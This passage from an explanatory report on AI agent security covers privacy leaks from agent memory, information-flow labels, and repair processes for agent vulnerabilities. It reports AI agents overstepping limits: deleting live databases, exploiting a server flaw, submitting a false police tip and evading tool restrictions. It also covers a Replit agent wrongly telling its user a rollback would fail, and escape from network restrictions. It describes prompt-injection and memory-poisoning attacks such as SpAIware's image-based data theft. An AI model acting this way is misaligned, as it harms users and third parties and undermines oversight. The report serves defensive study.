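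When the researchers simply instructed three of the models to identify the recipient and the applicable norms before writing, the rate of improper disclosure fell from 52% to 16%, and the share of messages that included everything required rose from 63% to 86%. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) similarly has the agent consider contextual integrity while planning. These methods still depend on the model's judgement, so they are better at preventing careless disclosure than at protecting an agent that is being deceived. The researchers also tested a separate model that removed private items from finished drafts, which did much worse. It had no information about the task, so it also removed necessary details, and only 23% of messages still had everything required.

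### Memory that joins separate parts of a life

Many assistants now keep information between conversations. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika in June and July 2026. The researchers invented two users with personal details so unusual that an assistant could repeat them only if it had remembered them. They had these users chat with each assistant, then tried to get the details back.

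On average, users could view about 20% fewer details than the assistants had stored. Deleting everything greatly reduced what the assistants revealed, but all five still revealed something, including details about health and self-harm. Users can also store information by accident. When the invented users pasted in text that happened to contain phrases such as "remember", Copilot stored 25% more sensitive details than without them. In a trial with email access, Gemini leaked remembered details to an outside recipient at a rate of 31.9%. The trial covered only one product, so it doesn't show how common such leaks are.

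An agent can also combine facts in its memory and reveal something the user never told it. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to note the date of an appointment and mentions the booking code in another session. Later, the agent reads a public directory in which that code stands for a counselling programme at a named clinic. These facts are harmless separately, but together they show that the user is going to counselling, where and when, and the agent might mention this while writing a packing list.

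The researchers built 288 invented cases of this kind and tried six memory systems with a small open-weight model, Qwen3.5-9B. They told the model not to reveal private facts the task didn't need. It still stated the complete sensitive fact in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system, and in 22.9% when it had the full history. A filter that checks each memory as the agent saves it can't prevent this, because the agent may not have saved the other clues yet. Larger models might follow the instruction better, but they may also be better at combining the clues.

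*Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model to be more helpful can make it bring up remembered details where they don't belong, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

### Memory as a lasting foothold

Attackers can use memory as well. A prompt injection normally affects only the conversation in which the agent reads it, but one saved to memory can affect every later conversation. Similarly, some cross-site scripting attacks on the web work only when a victim opens a particular link, while others are stored in a site's database and reach everyone who views the page.

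In 2024, Johann Rehberger demonstrated a flaw in ChatGPT's Mac app that he called SpAIware. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how a document or website contained hidden instructions that ChatGPT saved to its memory as if they came from the user. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server by loading an invisible picture whose web address contained the text. The theft continued even if the user closed the document and started a new chat.

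The attack needed two separate failures. ChatGPT let outside text change its memory, which it treated as a trusted record of the user's wishes, and the app could contact any server, whether or not the task required it. In September 2024, OpenAI blocked the use of images to send data out, which stopped the theft, but websites could still plant memories.

In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied the text files in which coding agents keep project rules and user preferences. They planted one of three instructions in the files of an invented software engineer, then gave the agent an ordinary request that didn't mention the instruction. The table shows how often the agent followed the planted instruction, in ten trials each. The Claude models ran in Claude Code and the GPT models in Codex.

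| Model | Write code that prints the user's private key | Install a package version with known flaws | Recommend a particular credit card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

The two stronger models always refused to expose the key, but they usually installed the package, which looked like normal project setup. With only ten trials, a 0% result is compatible with a true rate as high as about 26%. The columns also aren't directly comparable, because each instruction was in a different file.

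An agent can refuse a planted instruction and still leave it in place for later sessions. When the researchers ran several sessions in a row, Opus never recommended the card, but it left the planted rule in place nine times out of ten. It warned the user and asked whether to delete the rule. That is reasonable caution about editing someone's files, but a weaker model might obey the rule in a later session. GPT-5.2 never installed the package, but it copied the instruction into the file that Codex loads at the start of every session. Haiku added the key-printing code in 60% of first sessions and 100% of second sessions, apparently because the earlier code made the request look normal.

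Gadgil and colleagues began with the instructions already in the files. They had first tried to get the agents to write the instructions there by showing them outside text, but this rarely worked. A user could still import the instructions by copying someone else's configuration, as users commonly do. *MemHarmBench* (2026) examines the whole sequence, from when an agent first sees a planted instruction to when it stores the instruction and later acts on it.

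### Information-flow control with two labels

Gadgil and colleagues recommend that users review changes to important memory files, but people approve most requests from agents. Information-flow control doesn't depend on a person noticing the problem. It uses TaintDroid's method and adds a rule about where labelled data may go.

Suppose a stranger emails Alice to propose a meeting, and she asks her assistant to check her calendar and reply. The system uses two labels. "Private" marks data that outsiders shouldn't receive, and "untrusted" marks data that an outsider could have written. It works in three steps:

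1. Each tool labels what it returns. The stranger's email is untrusted and Alice's calendar is private.
2. Anything made from labelled data gets all the labels of its ingredients.
3. Before a tool call runs, ordinary code compares its labels with two rules. Private data may not go to outsiders, and an untrusted call may not change or delete files.

If *L* stands for a set of labels, the second step means that

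*L*(output) = *L*(input 1) ∪ *L*(input 2) ∪ … ∪ *L*(input *n*).

The symbol ∪ means that the output collects every label found on any input. The table follows the assistant's context as it works.

| What the model has read | Labels on its next output | Reply to the stranger | Change or delete files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's request | None | Allowed | Allowed |
| The stranger's email as well | Untrusted | Allowed | Refused |
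| Alice's calendar as well | Untrusted, private | Refused | Refused |

If the stranger's email contains a hidden instruction to send back Alice's calendar, the rules in the last row stop the theft even if the model obeys, without having to detect the attack. But they also stop the assistant from replying to the stranger at all, even to say that Alice is free on Tuesday, which is what she asked for.

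In an ordinary program, TaintDroid could track which variables came from the GPS receiver. A language model can use anything in its context to choose each word, so the system has to treat every output as depending on everything the model has read. The labels therefore build up as the context grows, a problem called label explosion. If one document in ten is private, an agent that reads 20 documents picked at random has an 88% chance of reading at least one private document (1 − 0.9^20). After that, it can't send anything to an outsider.

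### Ways round label explosion

FIDES, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2025, tries to keep labelled data out of the main model's context. Like CaMeL, it lets a model handle data without reading it. If a tool's result would add a label to the context, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model has three choices:

- It can pass the variable to another tool unread. The check on that tool call uses the variable's labels, and the model's context stays clean.
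- It can ask an isolated model, which has no tools, a question about the contents. FIDES can restrict the answer to a fixed form, such as a date or a yes or no.
- It can open the variable and read it, in which case its context takes on the labels.

For Alice's meeting, the isolated model would read the stranger's email and return only the proposed time. The main model would pass that time to the calendar tool, which would return yes or no. A hidden instruction in the email would never reach the main model, so it couldn't redirect the task. The assistant could also continue with other work afterwards, because its own context would have no labels.

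The yes or no still comes from Alice's private calendar, so somebody has to authorize sending it to the stranger, which security researchers call declassification. Alice could approve the reply herself, or the policy could allow the assistant to disclose whether she is free at a single time. Such an exception is safer when the answer can take only a few values, since a yes or no reveals little of the calendar. But a stranger who asks about every hour of the week could reconstruct most of it, so the policy would also need to limit the number of questions.

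FIDES helps less with the open-ended requests that CaMeL can't handle, because the assistant has to open a long email to deal with whatever comes up in it, and the labels then spread again.

Another approach is to start a fresh context for each task, but this removes everything the agent has learned along with the labels. A system can also choose what enters the context. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) proposes a boundary at that point to stop memories meant for one audience from reaching another. The most useful solution would be a way to tell which inputs influenced a particular output, so that a thank-you note would not have to carry the calendar's label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists this as an open research challenge.

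Even with perfect tracking, someone would still have to decide how to label the data. TaintDroid could label everything from the GPS receiver as location. Emails are harder to label by source, because one email may contain both an allergy that the caterer needs to know about and a diagnosis that the caterer doesn't. With a single "private" label, the system would have to block both or allow both. Labels based on contextual integrity would need to record what each piece of information is, whom it concerns, and who may receive it on what terms. A language model would probably have to assign these labels, and it would sometimes make mistakes.

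### Never combining all three abilities

A simpler rule, which needs no labels, is not to give one agent all three ingredients of data theft: private data, untrusted text and outside communication. Simon Willison proposed this in 2025 and called the combination the "lethal trifecta". Meta published a similar "Rule of Two" that year, which broadens the third element to include the ability to change things and calls for human supervision if an agent needs all three.

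Alice could apply the rule to her assistant in three ways.

| What she removes | What the assistant can still do | What she loses |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Answer strangers using public information | Replies that depend on her calendar or files |
| Untrusted text | Search her files and write to other people | Help with incoming mail |
| Outside communication | Read everything and draft replies for her | Automatic sending and web browsing |

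The rule is easy to understand, and companies can apply it when designing a product, without waiting for better models. It is also strict, since a useful email assistant has all three abilities almost by definition. An assistant that only drafts replies for Alice to send keeps much of the benefit, provided she reads them first.

Blocking outside communication takes more than removing the assistant's tools for sending messages. SpAIware sent data out by loading an image, and the attack on Claude Code did so by looking up a computer's name. The rule is meant to prevent data theft, so it offers little protection against a planted instruction that makes the assistant delete files or write a false summary. It also doesn't stop the assistant from carelessly disclosing information to someone like the caterer, which can happen without any untrusted text.

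Memory creates another gap. Suppose Alice's assistant browses the web on Monday with no access to her private data, and saves a note about what it found. On Tuesday it works with her private files and can send email, but reads nothing from outsiders. It appears to follow the rule on both days, but if it loads Monday's note on Tuesday and the note contains a planted instruction, it has all three elements at once. To prevent this, the note would have to keep its "untrusted" label, as files did in TaintDroid, and any session that loaded it would have to count as having read untrusted text.

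## Safety: damage done without an attacker

Labels that track untrusted text can stop a stranger's email from making Alice's assistant delete her old contracts. They don't help if the assistant has read only her own files and deletes the contracts by mistake.

Browsers and phones offer little guidance on this problem because the same-origin policy, app sandboxes and store review mostly guard against hostile pages and apps. Ordinary programs can also destroy data through bugs, but an agent chooses its own steps and may choose a destructive one while working on an ordinary request. For example, a law professor asked a Claude agent to renumber pages, and it deleted the syllabus and a year of lecture notes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

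A closer precedent is the way companies guard against mistakes by their own staff. They keep backups, limit what each account can do and require a second signature on large payments. These methods are much older than AI agents, but companies have not always applied them to agents.

### The Replit database

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was using Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs programs, to build an app for a database of business contacts. He had been working with the agent for nine days, according to a press report reprinted in the Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. He told the agent to freeze the code, meaning to change nothing, but when he returned, it had erased the database.

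Lemkin's company, SaaStr, wrote that the agent had direct access to the live database because the app used one database for both development and real data. After some queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that destroyed live records. Lemkin had repeatedly told it not to make changes, including eleven times in capital letters, but these instructions were only text in the agent's prompt, and no software enforced them.

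The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, would not work. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data, and Lemkin posted that the rollback had worked. If he had kept believing the agent, he might have given up on data that still existed.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began separating development databases from live ones automatically and added a mode in which the agent can only plan. Replit now connects the agent's sessions to the development database, so its changes don't directly alter live data. Professional developers had kept the two apart long before agents existed, but Replit made the separation automatic only after an agent deleted a customer's data.

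### The PocketOS database

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the company was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing changes.

The agent looked for an access token, which works like a password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said in an account quoted by The Daily WTF that the company had created the token to add and remove web domains. He said nobody at PocketOS knew the token also allowed every other action, including deleting an entire storage volume, on the company's account with Railway, which hosted its data.

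Railway carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation. The backups were on the same volume as the live data, so they were deleted too, as TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* explains. PocketOS was down for 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, and its staff started rebuilding customers' bookings from payment receipts and emails. Railway then recovered the data, apparently in full, Tom's Hardware reported. Particle News attributes the recovery to disaster backups that Railway kept elsewhere.

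Railway already had a safeguard that would have helped. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway explains that people who delete a volume through the company's dashboard have 48 hours to change their minds. The delay did not cover deletions through the interface that programs and agents use. According to daily.dev, Railway has since extended the delay to that interface, delayed the deletion of backups, and started offering agents a connection with short-lived tokens and narrower permissions.

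Both cases became public because a founder posted about them, so they are poor evidence of how often agents destroy data. They are better evidence about access, because each agent could reach live data that its task didn't require it to change. Each customer got the data back because a copy survived where the agent couldn't reach it.

### What Claude did on real websites

Agents can also cause trouble for people unconnected to the user. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of incident from the company's tests and internal work. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged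 to American federal, state or local agencies.

Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* gives examples. After a university's analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview used a flaw in the university's server to finish its calculations. In another case, which looks more like a misunderstanding, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before submitting a form but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page.

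The most widely reported incident happened during a test in which Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. On 18 July, the model sent a tip through the site claiming that the sender remembered seeing someone near a street named on the page. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but didn't mention submitting forms. Anthropic initially thought the model was inventing sample content and apparently wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

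Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The tip never reached investigators because the site had marked it as spam, but the police still called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal across all the cases it has found. It may not have found them all, and an ordinary customer would probably be slower to notice than a company that reviews its models' transcripts.

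Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards* reports that Anthropic cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. The company also stopped some public tests or moved them offline, and updated its web tools to detect and block this kind of behaviour. The updated tools blocked every reported case in Anthropic's tests, but its engineers already knew about those cases, so the result is weak evidence that the tools would block new ones. Anthropic is also removing or fixing training tasks that rewarded models for working around restrictions, and extending its alignment training from coding to web search and computer use.

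None of these incidents involved a customer's agent, and released products may have more protection. In a September report on more serious incidents, Anthropic noted that the tests had lacked safeguards that come with its products. It also recreated one of those incidents in a simulation with two newer models. The newer models took harmful actions much less often than the original model, but still at rates Anthropic found concerning. They took these actions only after stating that the environment was simulated.

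Results from simulated tests are hard to apply to real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reasoned about what a test was meant to measure. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so a simulation can make a model look worse than it is. A simulation could also make a model look better than it is, if the model behaves well only when it recognises a test.

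### Limits that work whatever the cause

Better training makes a model's harmful requests less common. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that a limit enforced outside the model should stop them whether they come from an attacker, a model's error or a goal the model pursues that its developers didn't intend. The reference monitor that enforces the limit bases its decision only on the request and the policy. If the policy forbids an action and no request can bypass the monitor, the action doesn't happen.

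At PocketOS, a token that worked only for web domains would have provided such a limit. Railway would have refused to delete the volume whether the agent was confused, following a stranger's instructions or trying to sabotage the company. A prompt injection detector would not have helped if, as Crane's account suggests, nobody had attacked the agent.

The argument holds only if the policy forbids the action, and it might not. The instructions in the Philadelphia test had no rule about forms, so a monitor enforcing the same instructions would have let the tip through. Some tasks also require dangerous permissions. If Alice asks her assistant to clear out old files, it needs permission to delete files, and it may delete the wrong ones.

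The cause also affects how complete the limits need to be. An agent that makes a careless mistake will hit a gap in them only by chance, but one that keeps trying to finish a blocked task may, like an attacker, try one route after another until something works.

### Whether capable models can defeat their limits

One objection is that models will get better at finding these gaps until nothing can confine them. The agents that got around their network restrictions at OpenAI also compromised systems there and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of their safeguards were switched off, but no outside attacker was directing them.

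*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that enforcement in that incident was incomplete, so the escape doesn't show that complete enforcement would fail. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* gives this some support. The company used automated monitors to search transcripts of recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. It found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox to reach something it shouldn't in the evaluations run inside its sandbox tooling. It did find that models had used configuration mistakes, though none led to a compromise of outside systems.

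This reply could excuse any failure, since people can describe almost every escape afterwards as a gap in enforcement. In practice, engineers need to find the gaps before a model does. The paper acknowledges that this is difficult, especially when confinement depends on large, general-purpose services. It also treats the model as a potential attacker of the monitor, so the monitor has to withstand hostile requests as well as judge them correctly.

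The paper gives reasons for outside limits beyond past incidents. People can read a written policy to see why a request was refused, and software can check the policy for mistakes. If the monitor works correctly, removing a permission never allows something the policy already prohibited. Retraining a model doesn't guarantee this, because correcting one behaviour can change others.

Developers can still use models to add protection. Anthropic now runs a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When it flags one, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier can miss an attempt, but ending the task after the first one it catches prevents the agent from trying another route.

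### Undo, staging copies and spending limits

No policy will forbid every mistake, so developers also try to make mistakes easier to repair.

Undo works only if the agent can't destroy the saved copy and someone notices the problem in time. PocketOS's ordinary backups failed because they were on the volume the agent deleted. A 48-hour delay is long enough to notice that a whole database is missing, but perhaps not that an agent has changed a few customers' records. Undoing a mistake can also destroy good work. The Stack points out that Replit's rollback discards everything that happened after the saved point, including people's own edits and changes to the database. A car rental company that restored its database from a morning backup would lose the bookings made since then.

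Backups can fail for other reasons too. In October 2026, the makers of a Swedish television show lost months of editing because their backup system had failed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. A newspaper's sources said an AI agent had deleted the finished season, while the broadcaster blamed human error, but a working backup would have helped in either case.

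A staging copy gives an agent something disposable to work on, but it protects the live system only if the two are properly separate. PocketOS's agent was working in a staging environment when it found a token that could delete live data. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports a similar failure that a developer described on Reddit in 2026. A Claude Code agent was clearing out a test folder containing 614 links to folders of live files. It followed the links and deleted 48,218 live files in less than two minutes, along with the stored history that could have restored them.

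A practice copy may also be unavailable when the agent acts. In one of Anthropic's tests, an unreleased model submitted a real government form because the practice version didn't load or the model closed it by accident. Even a successful test can give false confidence. Summer Yue, the Meta researcher whose agent deleted her emails, had first tried it on a test inbox, where it worked correctly, according to 24 Kanal's *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия*.

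A spending limit caps a loss even if nobody predicted its cause. If Alice gives her assistant a payment card with a limit of $100 a day, a mistake can't cost her more than $100 that day. Her total loss still depends on how quickly she notices. If she took 72 days, as Anthropic did with the false tip, she could lose $7,200.

Developers can limit other actions in the same way. Yue's agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails, so a limit of 20 an hour would have given her time to stop it. The same limit would not have helped PocketOS, where one request deleted everything.

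None of these measures can take back a message that someone has read. If Alice's assistant sends her diagnosis to the caterer, she can ask the caterer to delete the email, but the caterer will still know. The assistant could save the email as a draft, or the mail program could wait before sending it, but Alice would have to catch the mistake before it went out.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends asking users to confirm high-stakes or irreversible actions. Because people become less attentive as they see more prompts, an agent should avoid asking about actions that are easy to reverse. Alice's assistant could label and archive her mail without asking, keep deleted messages for 30 days, and ask her only before it sends an email.

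## How flaws are found and repaired after release

Backups and confirmation prompts limit the damage a mistake does to one user. To protect everyone else, the developer has to learn about the flaw, fix it and update every copy of the product. Browser and phone makers took more than 20 years to build a dependable process for this. The process works for some flaws in agents, but it depends on a flaw behaving the same way each time someone tests it, and with a language model it often doesn't.

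### How a browser flaw gets fixed

Suppose a researcher discovers that a web page can read files on a visitor's computer. The repair has five steps:

1. The researcher reports the flaw privately to the browser's maker. Netscape began paying for such reports in October 1995, in an early bug bounty. Mozilla started its programme in 2004, and Google started one for Chrome in 2010.
2. The flaw gets a CVE number, so that everyone discussing it knows they mean the same one. MITRE launched the CVE list in September 1999, when security companies were still using different names for the same flaws.
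3. An engineer finds the faulty code, changes it and checks that the attack no longer works.
4. The new version reaches users. Firefox gained automatic updates in 2005, and Chrome has updated itself without asking since its release in 2008. In 2009, Thomas Duebendorfer of Google and Stefan Frei of ETH Zurich found that 97% of active Chrome users had a new version within three weeks, compared with 85% for Firefox.
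5. Other developers learn to avoid the mistake. OWASP, a non-profit founded in 2001, published its first list of the ten most serious flaws in web applications in 2003. The list included injection and cross-site scripting, and many companies came to use it in training and testing.

### Fixes that never reached Android phones

Android is an example of the fourth step failing. Google could fix Android's code quickly, but each phone maker had its own version of Android, chip makers supplied part of the software, and mobile networks often tested updates before passing them on. Any of them could delay a fix or never release it.

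In April 2015, researcher Joshua Drake reported a set of flaws, later called Stagefright, in the code Android used to process video. An attacker could exploit them by sending a multimedia message. Google added Drake's fixes to its own code within two days, but his company estimated that 950 million phones were exposed, and most of their owners had to wait for the phone manufacturers to release the fixes. That year, Daniel Thomas, Alastair Beresford and Andrew Rice of the University of Cambridge estimated that, on average, 87.7% of Android devices were exposed to at least one of 11 known critical flaws.

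Google began publishing monthly security updates for Android in August 2015. In 2017 it separated the chip makers' code from the rest of Android, which made updates easier to prepare. In 2019, 11 years after the first Android phone, it began updating some parts of the system directly through its app store.

An agent that runs on its vendor's servers avoids most of this delay, since one update reaches every user. Other agents depend on a chain of suppliers much like Android's. A company might install an open-source agent that uses another project's toolkit, a third company's model and several strangers' skills. If the toolkit's developers fix a flaw, the agent's developers have to adopt the new version, and then the company has to install the updated agent. A fix can easily stall at either step, as it did with most of the vulnerable skills that Li and colleagues followed.

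### What vendors accept as a flaw

The first step can fail if the vendor doesn't consider the reported flaw a vulnerability. More than 60 days before publishing their browser study, Roesner and Kohlbrenner reported their findings to all seven vendors. Brave, Google and Microsoft acknowledged the report and gave thoughtful answers. OpenAI declined it, and Anthropic had not replied when the paper came out. The paper lists Firefox and Perplexity as not having replied either. The study's website lists Firefox as both declining and not replying, and gives no answer for Perplexity.

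Answers from so few vendors can't establish how the industry treats such reports, and an acknowledgement doesn't mean that a vendor fixed anything. OpenAI declined because the report lacked a full end-to-end injection. Asking for a working attack is a reasonable way to sort the many speculative reports that security teams receive, but this report concerned a missing barrier between websites. Such a barrier is most useful when an injection has already succeeded. A vendor that acts only on complete attacks may block each attacker's text without adding the barrier.

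Some developers exclude a whole kind of flaw from their bounty and CVE policies. LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building agents, has a feature that turns a question in English into an SQL command and runs it. An attacker can phrase a request so that the model writes a command to delete a table. A prepared statement doesn't help, because the model writes the whole command instead of only supplying values for a fixed one. When researchers reported this, a LlamaIndex developer replied that such a feature would always have exploits and that people building on it had to use it safely. The project's policy generally made SQL flaws ineligible for a bounty or a CVE number, although this one was assigned CVE-2024-23751.

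The developer has a point, since a database administrator may want to delete a table. Whether the behaviour is a flaw depends on who can type the request, which the developer of a toolkit can't know. The people who can know may never read the project's security policy.

Other vendors do give CVE numbers to attacks that use prompt injection. Microsoft assigned CVE-2025-32711 to a flaw in its Copilot assistant that let a hostile email extract a company's internal data. The attack that used ping to take secrets from Claude Code's users also has a number. In both cases, researchers could name a product and a specific harm. A CVE entry is harder to write for a model's general tendency to trust its input.

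### 221 flaws in 50 agent applications

The most detailed evidence on repairs comes from open-source software. Shen, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications*, collected 221 vulnerabilities in 50 of the most popular agent projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They searched the CVE database, the projects' own security notices and public discussions of bugs. The discussions mattered because developers had quietly fixed some flaws that no database recorded. Official entries could also mislead, as when one described a flaw as a missing permission check although it let attackers run code.

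The researchers sorted the flaws into 14 types. Severity scores run from 0 to 10.

| Type of flaw | What an attacker can do | Number | Average severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection | Run their own code | 48 | 9.2 |
| Path traversal | Reach files outside the intended folder | 39 | 8.2 |
| Faulty login or permission checks | Act without the proper authority | 35 | 7.5 |
| Server-side request forgery | Make the server contact addresses they can't reach themselves | 20 | 7.4 |
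| Cross-site scripting | Run a script in another user's browser | 20 | 6.7 |
| Denial of service | Stop the application from working | 16 | 6.5 |
| SQL injection | Read or change the database | 15 | 8.7 |
| Seven other types | Various | 28 | 3.1 to 8.3 |

Most of these flaws are of kinds already found in ordinary software. Only 82 of the 221 (37%) involved a part that ordinary applications lack, such as the model or its prompts. Of those 82, 52 came from passing the model's output straight to a tool without checking it, including the LlamaIndex flaw.

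Developers often responded quickly. They attempted to fix 159 of the flaws, 133 of them within 60 days, and the median time was 11 days. They ignored or disputed 52 reports, and acknowledged another ten without acting on them.

Developers tried to fix 159 of the 221 flaws. Shen and colleagues judged that 104 of these were no longer exploitable, 12 were safe only if users configured the software correctly, and 43 remained exploitable. The researchers counted the 12 as successes, which put the success rate at 73%, but developers had fully closed only 47% of the original 221 flaws.

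Flaws in which a model's output reached a tool unchecked were much harder to fix. They account for 24 of the 43 failures, so at least 46% of the 52 flaws in this group remained after an attempted fix, compared with 11% of the other 169.

PALChain, a module in the toolkit LangChain, answered arithmetic and logic questions by having a model write a Python program and then running it. An attacker could get the model to write a program that took over the computer. LangChain's developers blocked a list of dangerous commands, but researchers found another way to reach them. The developers extended the list, researchers got past it again, and the developers extended it a second time. By then the module had three CVE numbers. One developer concluded that a list of forbidden operations can never guarantee safety, because there are too many ways to do the same thing in Python.

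A list of permitted operations would have been safer but would have limited what the module could calculate. LangChain instead moved PALChain to a separate package of experimental code that it did not present as ready for real products. The move warned developers about the risk but left the flaw in place for anyone who used the package. Of the 43 failed repairs, 17 consisted only of a warning or a move like this one, and 24 relied on incomplete filters.

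Running the program in a sandbox would limit the damage whatever the model wrote, yet developers used isolation for only two of the flaws. A developer of Langflow, another toolkit, thought that there were too many ways to escape a sandbox for one to be worth adding, and that administrators should stop their clients from running code. Isolation also costs money when an application has millions of users, and it can't protect a database that the agent is supposed to change. MetaGPT, an agent that writes software, has to run programs to test them, and some legitimate programs delete files.

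These results cover only publicly reported flaws in popular open-source projects, and commercial agents may do better or worse. The researchers chose the 60-day cutoff between fast and slow repairs themselves. Even so, the study suggests that speed is not the main obstacle to fixing the hardest flaws, since developers could publish a patch within days and still leave attackers a way in.

### Repairing a model

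Anthropic could fix the ping flaw by removing one command from a list, but no single line can be changed to stop a model from obeying a persuasive email. Further training may change other behaviour and may fail against an attack that is worded differently. Restricting what the agent may do fixes only the software around the model, not the model itself.

Checking that a model has been repaired is also harder. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from four allied countries, notes that an agent may act differently on prompts that appear identical. Suppose an attack worked on 5% of attempts before an update. Even if the update changed nothing, there is a 36% chance that the attack would fail 20 times in a row (0.95^20). A tester would need 59 failures in a row to bring that chance below 5%. Those attempts would also test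 only one wording of the attack, and a criminal could use another.

Products also change while people are studying them, as Gemini and Atlas did during the browser study. Someone who reports a flaw may find a month later that the attack no longer works, without knowing whether the vendor fixed the flaw, removed it by accident in training, or only made the attack succeed less often. The next model could bring the flaw back. A CVE entry normally lists the affected versions, but this helps little if the vendor replaces the model without changing the product's name or version number.

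Developers can keep a collection of past attacks and run them against every new version. This catches old flaws that return, but the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues show that passing these tests is little evidence against new flaws. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend keeping earlier versions, so an organisation can return to one that behaved well. This works only if the vendor still offers the old model, and going back also restores any weaknesses the newer version fixed.

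### Guidance and standards

CISA and its partners released the joint guidance on 1 May 2026. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, never to give them broad or unrestricted access, and to extend their powers in stages. It also says that, until standards and testing mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and should put the ability to reverse mistakes ahead of efficiency. The advice is voluntary and much stricter than common practice. Alice's email assistant, for example, would break the first rule by reading her private mail.

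The agencies also warned that existing lists of threats, including OWASP's list for language models, may miss attacks specific to agents. OWASP had begun to fill this gap in December 2025 with its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*, which the guidance includes in its further resources. The list starts with goal hijacking, in which an attacker changes what an agent is trying to do, followed by misuse of tools and abuse of identity and privileges. Like the 2003 list, it is voluntary and gives developers shared names for common failures. But nobody has a fix that works for goal hijacking, as developers did for SQL injection in 2003.

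NIST is working on standards that could eventually make agents easier to investigate and stop. Its AI Agent Standards Initiative, launched on 17 February 2026, will produce voluntary guidelines, according to Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*. The same month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) set out a draft plan for a project on verifying agents' identities and permissions. The draft drew more than 600 responses, and NIST followed it on 27 October with ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

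Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026) summarises the principles. Each agent should have its own identity, which investigators can trace to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to withdraw, and it should leave a record that it cannot alter. If Alice's assistant uses her account, her mail provider's records may not show whether she or the assistant deleted a folder, and she might have to change her password to cut off the assistant. If the assistant had a separate identity, the provider could tell which of them deleted the folder and block only the assistant. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten principles, and it has yet to publish its detailed practice guide.

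American agencies have also begun to define what counts as an incident. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) describes ten voluntary practices that NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published on 16 October, mainly for organisations that train or test agents. The agencies define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's rules. An action caused by prompt injection doesn't qualify, because the attacker instructed it.

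This distinction helps researchers study what models do on their own, but a company may not know at first which kind of incident it has. If an agent deletes a folder, someone has to check everything the agent had read to rule out a planted instruction. NIST also plans to update its main guide to incident response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency may cover cyberattacks in one part and malfunctions and misuse in another. NIST's workshop report warns that procedures built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI.

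### What European law requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act does create legal duties. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting and severe incidents affecting a product's security, according to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The duty also covers products that were on the market before that date. ENISA runs the website that receives the reports and passes them to national response teams.

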